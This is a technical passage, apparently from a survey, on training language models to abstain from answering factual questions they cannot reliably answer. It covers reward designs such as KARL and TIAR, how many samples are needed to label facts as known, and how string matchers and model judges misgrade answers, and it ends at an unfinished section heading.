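With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model loses nothing by guessing. *TruthRL* (2025) introduced a three-way reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Builders don't have to label questions as known or unknown. These are Kalai and colleagues' scores with a penalty of one point, so abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the model's chance of being right is below 50 percent.

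Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that this reward can push a model into what they call an "abstention trap". Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. Its mean reward is −0.75, so both abstentions score above the mean and become more likely, even if the model would have answered correctly on a ninth attempt. Early in training, groups like this far outnumbered groups that contained both an abstention and a right answer, and the model learned to abstain on questions it could answer. In the worst run, it soon abstained on everything. Every reply then earned 0, and learning stopped. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically.

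KARL makes the reward depend on eight replies that the model writes to each question. The question counts as "solvable" if at least one is correct.

| Group of eight replies | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is correct | (cannot occur) | +1 | −1 |

*REIN* (2026) uses the same test of one correct reply. It describes the result as an estimate that depends on the current model, the number of replies and the sampling settings. According to the paper, this estimate cannot show that the knowledge is absent from the model's weights.

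The new reward alone did not prevent excessive caution. When Gao and colleagues used it from the start, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on half of the test questions and got 36 percent right, less than before training. They therefore split training into two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use the plain reward of 1 or 0, under which a group with no right answer has no effect, so the model can practise recalling facts without being pushed to abstain. The other half use the new reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

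Both parts of the first stage are necessary. When the first stage used only the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not restore abstention because reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model produces.

Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and used a larger Llama model to grade answers. The table shows the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers on test questions from the same collection.

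| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| R-Tuning, with several samples | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 9.3 / 87.4 / 3.3 |
| Plain reward (1 or 0) | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

KARL greatly reduced wrong answers while slightly increasing right ones, which no other method in the table did. It beats the three-way reward on both models under Gao and colleagues' combined reliability score. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, the better method depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, KARL leads on Llama by 26.0 to 23.4, but the three-way reward leads on Qwen by 6.8 to 2.1. This is because KARL gave many more right answers than the three-way reward on Qwen, but its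 wrong answers increased by even more.

The fixed labels did worst when the style of question changed. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the untrained Llama model got 81.7 percent right. After R-Tuning, it got 10.3 percent right and abstained on 87.8 percent. With KARL, it got 80.0 percent right. This is strong evidence that this version of R-Tuning made the model abstain too often, though it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of fine-tuning on a stock reply.

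A builder who recomputes the labels still has to choose the questions well. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions it already got right about 90 percent of the time, it almost never abstained on the test and got 51 percent wrong. Training only on questions it got right about 10 percent of the time worked nearly as well as the normal mixture.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, kept the three-way reward but changed how strongly training favours abstention. They calculated *p̂*, the share of attempted answers in a group that are right, and added 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention. This adjustment is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all do. Adding it to the reward instead would raise the group's average reward on hard questions, which would weaken the encouragement for rare right answers. When they tried that, accuracy fell by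 0.76 percentage points.

The final method beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench and left accuracy almost unchanged. The lead is narrow and comes from single training runs. The benchmark also focuses on questions that are vague, outdated or unanswerable, so it does little to test how the method handles facts that a model recalls only sometimes.

### A question the model gets right three times in ten

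Imagine a fourth model, D, facing the Boardwalk question. In ten attempts it names Oasis three times and other Manchester bands seven times. The recipes would treat it like this:

| Recipe | Verdict | What training teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | "Uncertain" with a chance of 7 in 10, if the one prediction is a random draw | "Oasis", usually followed by "I am unsure"; in the variant, usually an abstention |
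| Cheng and colleagues | Unknown, because seven answers are wrong | Abstention |
| Llama 3 | Unclear, because Meta does not define "consistently" wrong | Abstention only if seven wrong answers in ten are enough |
| Phi-4 | Usually wrong, sometimes right | Abstention in fine-tuning; then Oasis over abstention, and abstention over the other bands |
| Gao and colleagues | Solvable in about 94 percent of groups of eight | Oasis, with a penalty for abstaining |
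| Pan and colleagues | Right in fewer than half of its attempts | Abstention, with its advantage raised by about 0.4 |

The two reinforcement learning methods differ most. Under KARL, all eight replies are wrong only about 6 percent of the time (0.7⁸), so training nearly always discourages abstention. For D, the three-way reward averages −0.4 points for answering and 0 for abstaining, and Pan and colleagues' adjustment favors abstention further.

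KARL's choice makes sense if D has stored the fact but recalls it unreliably, because rewarding "Oasis" each time it appears could make that recall reliable. But if D has stored only that the club was in Manchester and picks at random from four well-known local bands, it will still answer "Oasis" about two or three times in ten, and KARL will reward a guess. Three correct answers in ten are consistent with both explanations, and none of these recipes uses the pattern of wrong answers to distinguish between them.

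KARL's label can also change while D's knowledge stays the same. Suppose that seven of the eight replies in a group name a band. Going by the rewards alone, abstaining in the eighth has an expected value of about −0.84, well below the −0.4 for naming a band. If four of those seven replies are abstentions instead, only three attempts could show that the question is solvable. The expected value of abstaining then rises to about −0.31, which makes it the better choice. A label computed during training therefore reflects the model's current habits as well as its knowledge, which helps explain why Gao and colleagues needed a first stage that protects recall.

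Their published results, like Pan and colleagues', are totals for whole sets of questions, so they don't show what happened to questions like this one. Results are also hard to compare across papers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does not use TruthRL's gains as a direct benchmark for its own experiments, because the data and training settings differ. The same method name can also refer to different rules. Zhang and colleagues' main R-Tuning rule uses one prediction, but the "R-Tuning" that Pan and colleagues ran for comparison samples 256 replies and marks a question unknown only if all of them are wrong. That version would almost certainly count D's question as known.

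A builder can at least make the choice openly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the rewards of 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers but makes the reward for abstaining adjustable. For D the break-even value is −0.4, so a reward of −0.5 favours naming a band and a reward of −0.3 favours "I don't know".

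## How many samples are enough, and where is the line drawn?

Model D named Oasis in three of its ten attempts. Another ten attempts by the same model might give one correct answer, or five. The builder wants to know *p*, the chance that the model answers correctly on any one attempt. Sampling gives only an estimate of *p*, and the builder has to choose a cut-off to turn that estimate into a label.

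### What a handful of answers can reveal

If the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* correct answers in *n* attempts is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*. The chance that all of them are right is *p*ⁿ, and the chance that none is right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Cheng and colleagues counted a fact as known only if all ten answers were right. If the model recalls a fact 90 percent of the time, that fact passes the test only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the model is trained to abstain on about two-thirds of such facts. The opposite result, no correct answers in ten attempts, occurs about 3 percent of the time for model D, which has *p* = 0.3 (0.7¹⁰). The table shows how three rules treat facts with different values of *p*.

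| True *p* | None right in ten | All ten right | At least six right in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 3% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.7 | under 0.1% | 3% | 55% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 35% | 96% |
| 0.99 | under 0.1% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A rule that requires every answer to be right gets stricter as the builder collects more answers. With 20 attempts, a fact the model recalls correctly nine times in ten would pass only 12 percent of the time. A rule that requires only one right answer gets more lenient. A cut-off stated as a share, such as 75 percent, means the same thing however many samples are taken, and extra samples only make the estimate of how often the model is right more accurate.

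Adding samples reduces the error in the estimate of *p* slowly. With *n* answers, the typical error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many answers. For a fact with *p* = 0.5, the error is about 16 percentage points with ten answers, 5 with a hundred and 1.6 with a thousand. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), which trains models to state how confident they are, needs the probability itself and uses 1,000 samples per question in its main experiments. In its tests, too few samples did significant harm, but the gains from adding more shrank steadily.

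Very small values of *p* are the hardest to measure. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that a success rate below 1/*n* will probably look like zero in *n* samples, so it uses at least 16,384 answers to each maths problem. A builder of abstention data rarely needs such precision, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts should nearly always abstain. But ten wrong answers in ten attempts don't establish that *p* is anywhere near that low, since they are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with any *p* up to about 26 percent.

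Eight answers per question can be enough to estimate what share of facts a model gets right more than half the time. Calderon and colleagues found by resampling that eight answers gave this share to within about half a percentage point. Over thousands of questions, facts that fall below the halfway line by bad luck roughly balance those that land above it by good luck. These errors don't cancel out in a training set, because every mislabelled question is paired with the wrong reply.

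Some researchers use statistical tests instead of a fixed cut-off. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first tests whether most of a model's replies fall outside the available options, then whether the rest differ from random guessing, and finally whether one answer leads the others. In a trial with Llama 8B on questions about cancer treatments, the labels settled only after about 100 answers per question, spread over 20 rewordings. With fewer answers, the method would tend to label shaky knowledge "absent", because it uses that label when the test can't rule out guessing.

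These tests show whether a model picks one answer more often than the others, not whether it should give that answer. A model that picks the right option 60 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between two wrong ones has "consistent correct" knowledge in this scheme, even though it is wrong two times in five.

### What a mistake costs

To decide whether 60 percent is good enough, a builder needs to choose how many points, *c*, a wrong answer loses. Under the scoring rule described earlier, the model should answer when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). At *p* = 0.7, it should answer in a pub quiz where *c* is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent, but abstain in a medical reference tool where *c* is 3 and the threshold is 75 percent.

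The formula also works in reverse, so a cut-off of *t* implies a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), the form Kalai and colleagues use. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a 75 percent cut-off, but their formula gives 3.) A builder who picks a cut-off because it looks reasonable is therefore also picking a penalty. For example, *When to Trust Context* (2025) samples 32 answers and calls a fact "Highly Known" if at least 85 percent are right, which implies a penalty of about 5.7.

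| Rule for treating a fact as known | Cut-off | Implied penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: one right in eight | 12.5% | 0.14 |
| More than half right | 50% | 1 |
| Aijaz and colleagues: "known" | 75% | 3 |
| *When to Trust Context*: "Highly Known" | 85% | 5.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues: all right | 100% | No finite penalty is high enough |

A fact that a model gets right in 80 percent of its answers is known under the third rule, only "Maybe Known" under the fourth, and unknown under the last.

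Sometimes an outside party sets the penalty. In a 2025 contest run by Meta, systems that answered questions about photographs gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, trained their model with the same scoring but made the reward for a right answer adjustable. If that reward is *k*, answering has a positive expected reward when *p*, the chance of being right, exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), so raising *k* from 1 to 3 lowers the line from 50 to 25 percent. The team also considered blocking all answers in any subject area where none of their trained versions could score above zero.

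Outside a contest, the right penalty for a wrong answer is harder to find. Kalai and colleagues say it would ideally reflect the likely harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, as some school exams state their marking rules. One model could then behave well at every threshold. If the threshold isn't stated, a model that suits one user will abstain too often or too rarely for another.

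The scoring rule also helps with choosing the number of samples, because it shows which labelling mistakes lower the score most. Suppose *c* = 1 and a builder marks a fact as known if more than half of eight answers are right. A fact with *p* = 0.55 gets the wrong label about half the time, but abstaining on it loses only 0.1 points on average. Abstaining on a fact with *p* = 0.9 would lose 0.8 points, but that fact gets the wrong label only about once in 200 times. Labelling the first fact correctly 95 percent of the time would take roughly 270 answers, which is hardly ever worthwhile. Judged by expected score on the labelled questions alone, eight or ten answers are usually enough. Contradictory labels might also worsen the model's behaviour on other questions, which the scoring rule doesn't measure.

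### Moving the threshold

Cheng and colleagues tested the threshold directly by relabelling their trivia questions with cut-offs from one right answer in ten to ten in ten and fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on the resulting datasets. As the threshold rose, the model gave fewer right answers and abstained on more questions that its labels marked as unknown. Their main measure, the "truthful rate", is the sum of these two shares, and it also rose. With preference training, the best truthful rate was 74.3 percent at a threshold of five in ten and 77.9 percent at ten in ten. They concluded that raising the threshold makes a model more truthful but less helpful.

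The second half of that conclusion is safer than the first. Raising the threshold moves questions into the unknown group, where an abstention counts as truthful even if the model would have answered correctly nine times in ten. The measure can therefore improve simply because the definition changed. On Natural Questions, the strictest threshold puts 75.4 percent of the test questions in the unknown group, so a model that abstained on every question would score 75.4 percent. The best of the six methods Cheng and colleagues tried there scored 72.3 percent. The problem is less severe on their own trivia questions, where constant abstention would score only 55 percent.

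One of those six methods avoids choosing a single threshold. Cheng and colleagues combined the datasets from all ten thresholds with one in which every reply was an abstention, and put a confidence level in front of each question. A question that the model gets right seven times in ten appears with its answer at some levels and with "I don't know" at others. The model can learn from both because the confidence level determines which one applies. This model had a higher truthful rate at every threshold than models trained for that threshold alone, and users can make it more or less cautious without retraining. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar approach for tests. The model still abstained too often at the strictest setting, where it answered 27.4 percent of the trivia questions correctly, slightly below the 28.6 percent from ordinary fine-tuning.

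### Eight samples on 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues measured how much the labels depend on the number of samples. They took 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and had a separate model write a question about each one in Arabic and another in English. Five open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters answered every question eight times. A fact counted as known if at least 75 percent of the answers were right, weak if at least 25 percent were, and unknown otherwise. With eight usable answers, known meant six or more right, weak meant two to five, and unknown meant one or none.

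Most of these facts are obscure, and between 67 and 93 percent of them were unknown, depending on the model and the language. For over nine in ten of the unknown facts, none of the model's eight answers was right. Such facts take few samples to find. When the researchers used only one of the eight answers and flagged a fact as unknown if that answer was wrong, 91 to 97 percent of the flags agreed with the label based on all eight. Flagging every fact as unknown would have given 71 to 88 percent agreement.

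These figures are less reassuring for a builder worried about over-abstention. For gpt-oss-120B, the largest model, about 71 percent of the labels were unknown. If 91 percent of its flags were correct, the bottom of the range, then using one sample would wrongly flag roughly a quarter of the known or weak facts. These errors are a small share of all flags only because unknown facts are so much more common. On a set of familiar trivia, recallable facts would make up a far larger share of the abstentions.

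Separating known facts from weak ones takes more samples. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show that a fact is weak. Among facts whose full label was known or weak, one sample reproduced that label 57 to 79 percent of the time, two samples 75 to 87 percent, and four samples 88 to 94 percent. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples came from the same eight answers that determined the full label.

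A fresh test avoids that problem. The researchers had one model, Gemma 4 12B, answer the questions for 5,004 of the facts another eight times each. The new answers gave the same label for 98.9 percent of unknown facts and 93.3 percent of known facts, but for only 59.6 percent of weak ones. Only one of the 1,814 unknown facts changed to known.

The binomial formula explains most of this. A fact with *p* = 0.75 is exactly on the line between weak and known, and two batches of eight answers would give it the same label only 56 percent of the time. Even a fact with *p* = 0.5, in the middle of the weak range, would be labeled weak only 82 percent of the time. An unknown fact that the model never produces would get the same label in every batch. So a "weak" label often means little more than that the model got some answers right in this batch.

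Aijaz and colleagues therefore recommend a tiered budget. The builder samples one answer to every question, labels the question unknown if the answer is wrong, and samples at least four more answers if the first suggests that the model has some knowledge. If 120 questions in 1,000 need these extra samples, the builder needs about 1,480 answers instead of the 8,000 required for eight per question. For Gemma 4 12B, the researchers estimate that this cuts the time to label the whole collection on an eight-GPU machine from 39 hours to 7. The saving is only two- to threefold for models that reason at length before answering, because more of their questions need extra samples. Sampling also takes longest for these models, at an estimated 250 to 350 machine-hours for eight answers per question, compared with 7 for Llama 3.1 8B.

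This budget can go wrong in the first tier, where a single wrong answer is enough to dismiss a fact as unknown. A fact with *p* = 0.5 has an even chance of being dismissed there. A builder who mainly wants to avoid over-abstention could take two answers in the first tier and treat a fact as unknown only if both are wrong. This would require one more answer per question, but it would cut the chance of dismissing a fact with *p* = 0.9 from 10 percent to 1 percent.

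The value of *p* also depends on the language of the question and whether the model's reasoning mode is on. Gemma 4 12B knew 6.5 percent of the facts in Arabic and 10.0 percent in English, and these shares rose to 9.0 and 11.7 percent with reasoning on. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of *p* more precise but doesn't correct for using the wrong language or mode, so the labels should come from the conditions in which people will use the model.

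### Can a builder borrow another model's labels?

Builders could sample even less if the labels for one model also worked for another. Aijaz and colleagues tested this across model families. They measured the overlap between two models' sets of facts as the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. When they used one model's unknown facts to predict another's, 76 to 99 percent of the predictions were right, and the predictions included 79 to 99 percent of the second model's unknown facts.

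Here too, the predictions succeeded mostly because the facts were obscure. They were only 4 to 22 percentage points more accurate than calling every fact unknown. The results were stronger within one model family, where 98 percent of the facts unknown to Gemma 4 31B were also unknown to the 12-billion-parameter model.

The trivia labels that Cheng and colleagues borrowed from other models worked badly, as described earlier, but the two findings are compatible. Hardly any model can recall the facts in an obscure Wikipedia article, whereas different models get different ordinary trivia questions right. Borrowed labels are therefore most useful as a first guess about obscure facts, particularly when they come from a larger model of the same family. Aijaz and colleagues did not train a model on borrowed labels, so they did not show that 90 percent accuracy is good enough for training.

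### When similar questions get opposite labels

Any cut-off separates facts that are nearly alike. With a line at 50 percent, a model might learn to answer one question about a Manchester venue and abstain on another, although it had a 52 percent chance of being right on the first and a 48 percent chance on the second. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* calls this a "static conflict". In data sorted by correctness alone, the researchers found many pairs of questions that had nearly the same internal representation in the model but opposite training replies. They argued that these pairs teach a model to abstain on questions it could answer.

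Their method, CRaFT, was an early attempt to remove these conflicts. For open questions it works like this:

1. Sample ten answers to each question and record the share that are right. Also record the model's certainty, measured by how similar the ten answers are to one another.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on questions that it already answers correctly and consistently, then test all the questions again.
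3. Among questions below the cut-off, drop those on which the copy improved, since the model may learn to answer them during training anyway.
4. Of the questions above the cut-off, keep the ones with the most certain answers. Of those still below it, keep the ones with the least certain answers and replace their answers with "I don't know".

The third step deals with the "dynamic conflict" described earlier, in which a label goes out of date during training. The effect can be large. After the brief fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B improved on 69 percent of the multiple-choice questions for which it had given the right option a probability below one-half. On open trivia questions the figure was about 12 percent, and some of that must be luck. A model that answers a question correctly in two of ten samples will often get three or four right in another ten, even if it hasn't changed.

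The paper's written algorithm drops questions on which the score stayed the same, as well as those on which it improved. A question with no right answers in ten can't score any lower, so on open questions this version would discard every fact that the model never produced. Elsewhere the paper describes dropping only the questions on which the score improved, which makes more sense.

The table compares CRaFT with sorting by correctness alone, both on Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers, then the percentage of wrong ones.

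| Test questions | Correctness alone | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| TriviaQA (open) | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions (open) | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT's stated aim was to reduce over-abstention, but it mostly reduced wrong answers. Across two models and four tests, it gave fewer right answers in seven of the eight comparisons. Whether having fewer wrong answers makes up for having fewer right ones depends on *c*, the penalty for each wrong answer. On MMLU, CRaFT leads by only 43.7 points to 42.3 when *c* is 1, but by 24.5 to −0.9 when *c* is 3.

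The paper introduces a score meant to balance honesty and helpfulness without a setting for the user to choose, and CRaFT scores highest in all eight comparisons. Algebraically, the score equals the share of right answers minus *c* times the share of wrong ones, where *c* is the untrained model's ratio of right to wrong answers. For Llama 3 8B, this makes the penalty about 2 on MMLU, 4 on ARC-Challenge and 0.7 on Natural Questions. The penalty for mistakes is therefore largest on the easiest test, ARC-Challenge, which few builders would choose deliberately.

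### Drop the borderline questions or keep them?

CRaFT selects questions by certainty, but a builder can also leave out the questions near the line. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) labels a question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and filters out the rest. With ten answers, that removes questions with four, five or six right. For Model D, the Boardwalk question would be labeled unknown 65 percent of the time and known 1 percent of the time, and would otherwise be dropped.

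The sampling results support leaving out facts near the line. Weak labels are the ones that change on a retest, and a wrong decision about a fact near the line lowers the expected score only slightly. Leaving these facts out therefore removes much of the noise and loses little reliable information.

However, the borderline group can be large. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, the model answered 40 percent of the questions correctly some of the time but not reliably, and training on the half it knew better gave the best results. Leaving such questions out also means the model gets no examples of where to stop answering between the clear cases. CRaFT's filter keeps abstentions only where the model's answers are scattered, so it also tends to exclude confident errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer and a user is least likely to notice the hallucination.

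Filtering can also make a method look better than it is. The CASAL paper reports high accuracy on known questions and low accuracy on unknown ones, and notes that its strict threshold contributes to this sharp separation. A test set without borderline questions can't show how the trained model handles them.

The best choice depends on how the builder will use the label. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one target per question, so it seems sensible to sample the borderline questions further and drop those that remain close to the line. Preference pairs like Microsoft's, or a stated confidence level like Cheng and colleagues', can use these borderline questions without forcing them into one group. In either case, the builder should hold out a random selection of borderline questions for the final test.

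## How is an answer judged right or wrong?

A rule such as "six right in eight" counts the answers that a grader marked as right. The model appears to know less than it does if the grader rejects correct answers, and more if the grader accepts wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and the grader rejects a share *r* of correct answers and accepts a share *a* of wrong ones. The share of all answers that the grader accepts is

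*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

With *p* = 0.9, *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.03, this comes to 72 percent, so a fact the model recalls nine times in ten would miss a 75 percent cut-off. Extra samples don't help, because they improve the estimate of the accepted share, not of *p*. Grading errors also tend to cluster on particular questions. If the answer key lacks the name the model uses, the grader rejects all eight answers and the fact looks unknown.

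### Where grading errors come from

Labels can change drastically when the answer key lacks alternative names or translations. Aijaz and colleagues took their facts from Arabic Wikipedia, so at first their grader compared many English answers with Arabic keys. They then added aliases from redirect pages and from the links between Wikipedia's language editions. In a pilot with 200 facts, this raised the number counted as known in English from 6 to 30. For the remaining answers, they had a model they were not testing write translations and told it not to answer the question.

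An answer can also be correct but at a different level of detail from the answer key. Asked where Benedict is, a model might answer "Minnesota" when the key has "Hubbard County", which is in Minnesota. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that under-specified answers were among the hardest for its two best judge models to grade. Calderon and colleagues gave such answers a separate grade, "partially", and left them out of the score, which made their grader more stable. A builder could do the same, since "Minnesota" is poor evidence that the model should reply "I don't know".

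Graders need a rule for hedged answers. If the correct answer is Oasis, both "I'm not certain, but I think it was Oasis" and "It was Oasis, The Smiths or Happy Mondays" contain it, but the second is just a list of guesses. Aijaz and colleagues' grader never accepts a hedged answer. They found that this rule hid a correct answer for at most 0.21 percent of the facts labelled unknown, even for the model and language with the most hedging. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) accepts a hedged answer if it gives one final choice and that choice is right. It counts a list with no final choice as no attempt, so a model can't gain by naming every possibility.

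The answer key is sometimes wrong or out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people fact-check 400 answers from an existing collection. They estimate that about 30 percent of the answers the collection marks incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4 percent of those it marks correct are wrong. Correct answers were often marked incorrect because the collection's list of accepted answers was incomplete or old.

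Errors in the answer key do the most harm among the abstention examples. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 percent of a builder's questions, and the key is wrong for 3 percent of all the questions. The unknown group will contain the 19.4 percent that have correct keys and that the model can't answer, plus the 3 percent with wrong keys. The model can correctly answer four-fifths of that 3 percent, so more than a tenth of the abstention examples would train it to withhold a correct answer.

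Builders can avoid much of this by choosing facts that don't change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions that have a static answer, such as the capital of France, or that name a date, such as who was US president in 1995. Aijaz and colleagues checked 1,500 of their answer keys against the Wikipedia sentences they came from. They found no contradictions, but for 12.1 percent of the keys, the sentence alone didn't fully settle the answer.

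Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two correct answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta. If the answer key lists only one, a model that alternates between them will look as if it only partly knows the fact.

### An audit of one string matcher

Aijaz and colleagues' grader standardizes spelling, digits and dates, then checks whether the model's answer contains the correct answer or one of its aliases. To measure how often the grader was wrong, they had other language models regrade 1,080 answers from each of four models, judging by meaning. They weighted the results to match the mix of known, weak and unknown facts in the full collection.

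| Model that answered | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.5% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 7.2% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 10.7% | 2.8% | 13.4% |

In every row, most of the errors are correct answers that the string matcher rejected. These rejections lead to too many facts being labelled "unknown" and push the trained model towards abstaining too often, so the researchers treat their counts of unknown facts as upper limits.

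These percentages understate the string matcher's errors because they are shares of all answers, and most answers about such obscure facts are wrong. In a related test, the matcher accepted about 22 percent of gpt-oss-120B's Arabic answers and 31 percent of its English ones. If a further 10.7 percent were correct but rejected, the matcher missed roughly three in ten of the model's correct answers.

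The two judge models agreed on 94.5 to 95.9 percent of the answers that both graded. This agreement makes the audit more credible, but two judges can agree and both be wrong, particularly when they use the same answer key.

### String matching or a model judge?

Feng and colleagues compared several kinds of grader on the 384 of their answers that people could mark as correct or incorrect. The table gives each grader's average error. For a grader that only accepts or rejects answers, this is roughly the share it misjudges.

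| Grader | Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the key | 82% | 1% |
| Key appears somewhere in the answer | 28% | 6% |
| PEDANTS, a trained answer matcher | 16% | 32% |
| Model judge with the key, yes or no | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm, a model judge with the key and looked-up evidence | 8% | 7% |

Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects nearly any answer phrased as a full sentence. Searching for the key inside the answer works much better, but a model can match the key just by repeating words from the question. Aijaz and colleagues prevent this by never accepting a key that appears in the question, but then a correct answer can't match either, unless it uses another alias. A builder would do better to drop those questions than to label them unknown.

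Feng and colleagues designed FactForm, the last grader in the table. It accepts answers that match the key. When there is no match, it uses a short note based on Wikipedia passages, retrieved using only the question so that the model's answer can't influence the search. The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the form into a score. FactForm costs about four times as much per answer as an ordinary model judge and was no better than one when the key was complete. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a cheaper combination, which uses a model judge only when exact match fails.

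Other studies also found model judges to be a little over 90 percent accurate on short answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports 92 percent. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a GPT-5.6 judge agreed with human annotators on 90 to 93 percent of answers and was slightly lenient. Results can be much worse in other languages or with smaller judges. In *VākQA* (2026), a set of spoken questions in Telugu, replacing a Gemini judge with the smaller Gemma 3 12B lowered the scores of 46 percent of the answers and raised the scores of 21 percent. Gemini gave one correct answer 5 points, while Gemma gave it 1 because of how it was written.

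The judge's instructions can matter more than its size. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person check 900 answers from three small models, and 499 were correct. They first essentially asked seven judge models whether the answer key supported everything in each answer. GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the 499 correct answers, largely because they included true details that a short key doesn't mention. With a prompt about factual correctness instead, it rejected only 76, but it accepted 47 of the 401 wrong answers, up from 4. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording. Llama 3 8B was far too lenient under the second prompt, accepting 260 of the wrong answers.

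Valjakka and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if any specific detail in it is false, whereas Haas and colleagues grade only the part that answers the question. If a question asks for a band and the model replies "Oasis, in 1975", with the right band but the wrong year, the second rule gives the more useful label because the model answered the question correctly. But some builders also copy accepted replies into the training set, which would add the false year to the data. These builders need the second rule to label replies and the first to decide which text to copy.

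### When the judge disagrees with the key

Microsoft checked Phi-4's answers with a prompt that gives the judge the question, the answer, the answer key and any alternative forms of the key. The judge's job is to decide whether the answer matches the key, "NOT to solve the question". Whether the judge agrees with the key is irrelevant, because "there is a separate process for protests". The judge writes a short comparison and then chooses true, false or uncertain.

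This division of labour makes errors easier to find. If the judge follows the instruction, a bad key produces consistent rejections that someone can trace and correct. If the judge substitutes its own knowledge, some rejections come from the key and others from the judge, and the builder can't tell which. The builder still has to run the separate process. The questions most worth reviewing are those where the model keeps giving the same answer and the key rejects it, since these are either confident errors or faults in the key.

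Judge models don't reliably grade by the answer key, even when told to. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones and asked 13 judge models to grade strictly by the new key. With random replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new key. With plausible replacements, which are closer to the mistakes in real keys, it fell from 99.1 to 77.1 percent. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points with random replacements and 1.3 with plausible ones. The effect almost disappeared when the new key was the judge's own answer to the question, so the judges could follow the procedure when the key didn't conflict with their own answers.

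Microsoft wrote its prompts for GPT-4o, one of the worst affected judges. Lee and colleagues didn't test the Phi-4 prompt, but they tried firmer instructions on GPT-4o. These reduced its loss with plausible keys only slightly, from 22.0 to 20.2 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason first reduced that loss to 17.8 points but increased the loss with random keys.

A judge that overrides the answer key sometimes accepts a correct answer that a bad key would reject, but it can also introduce an error when the key is up to date and the judge's knowledge is not. Feng and colleagues found that when earlier judges declined to decide, 79 to 89 percent of the answers were correct, so counting "uncertain" verdicts as wrong would add to over-abstention.

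### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

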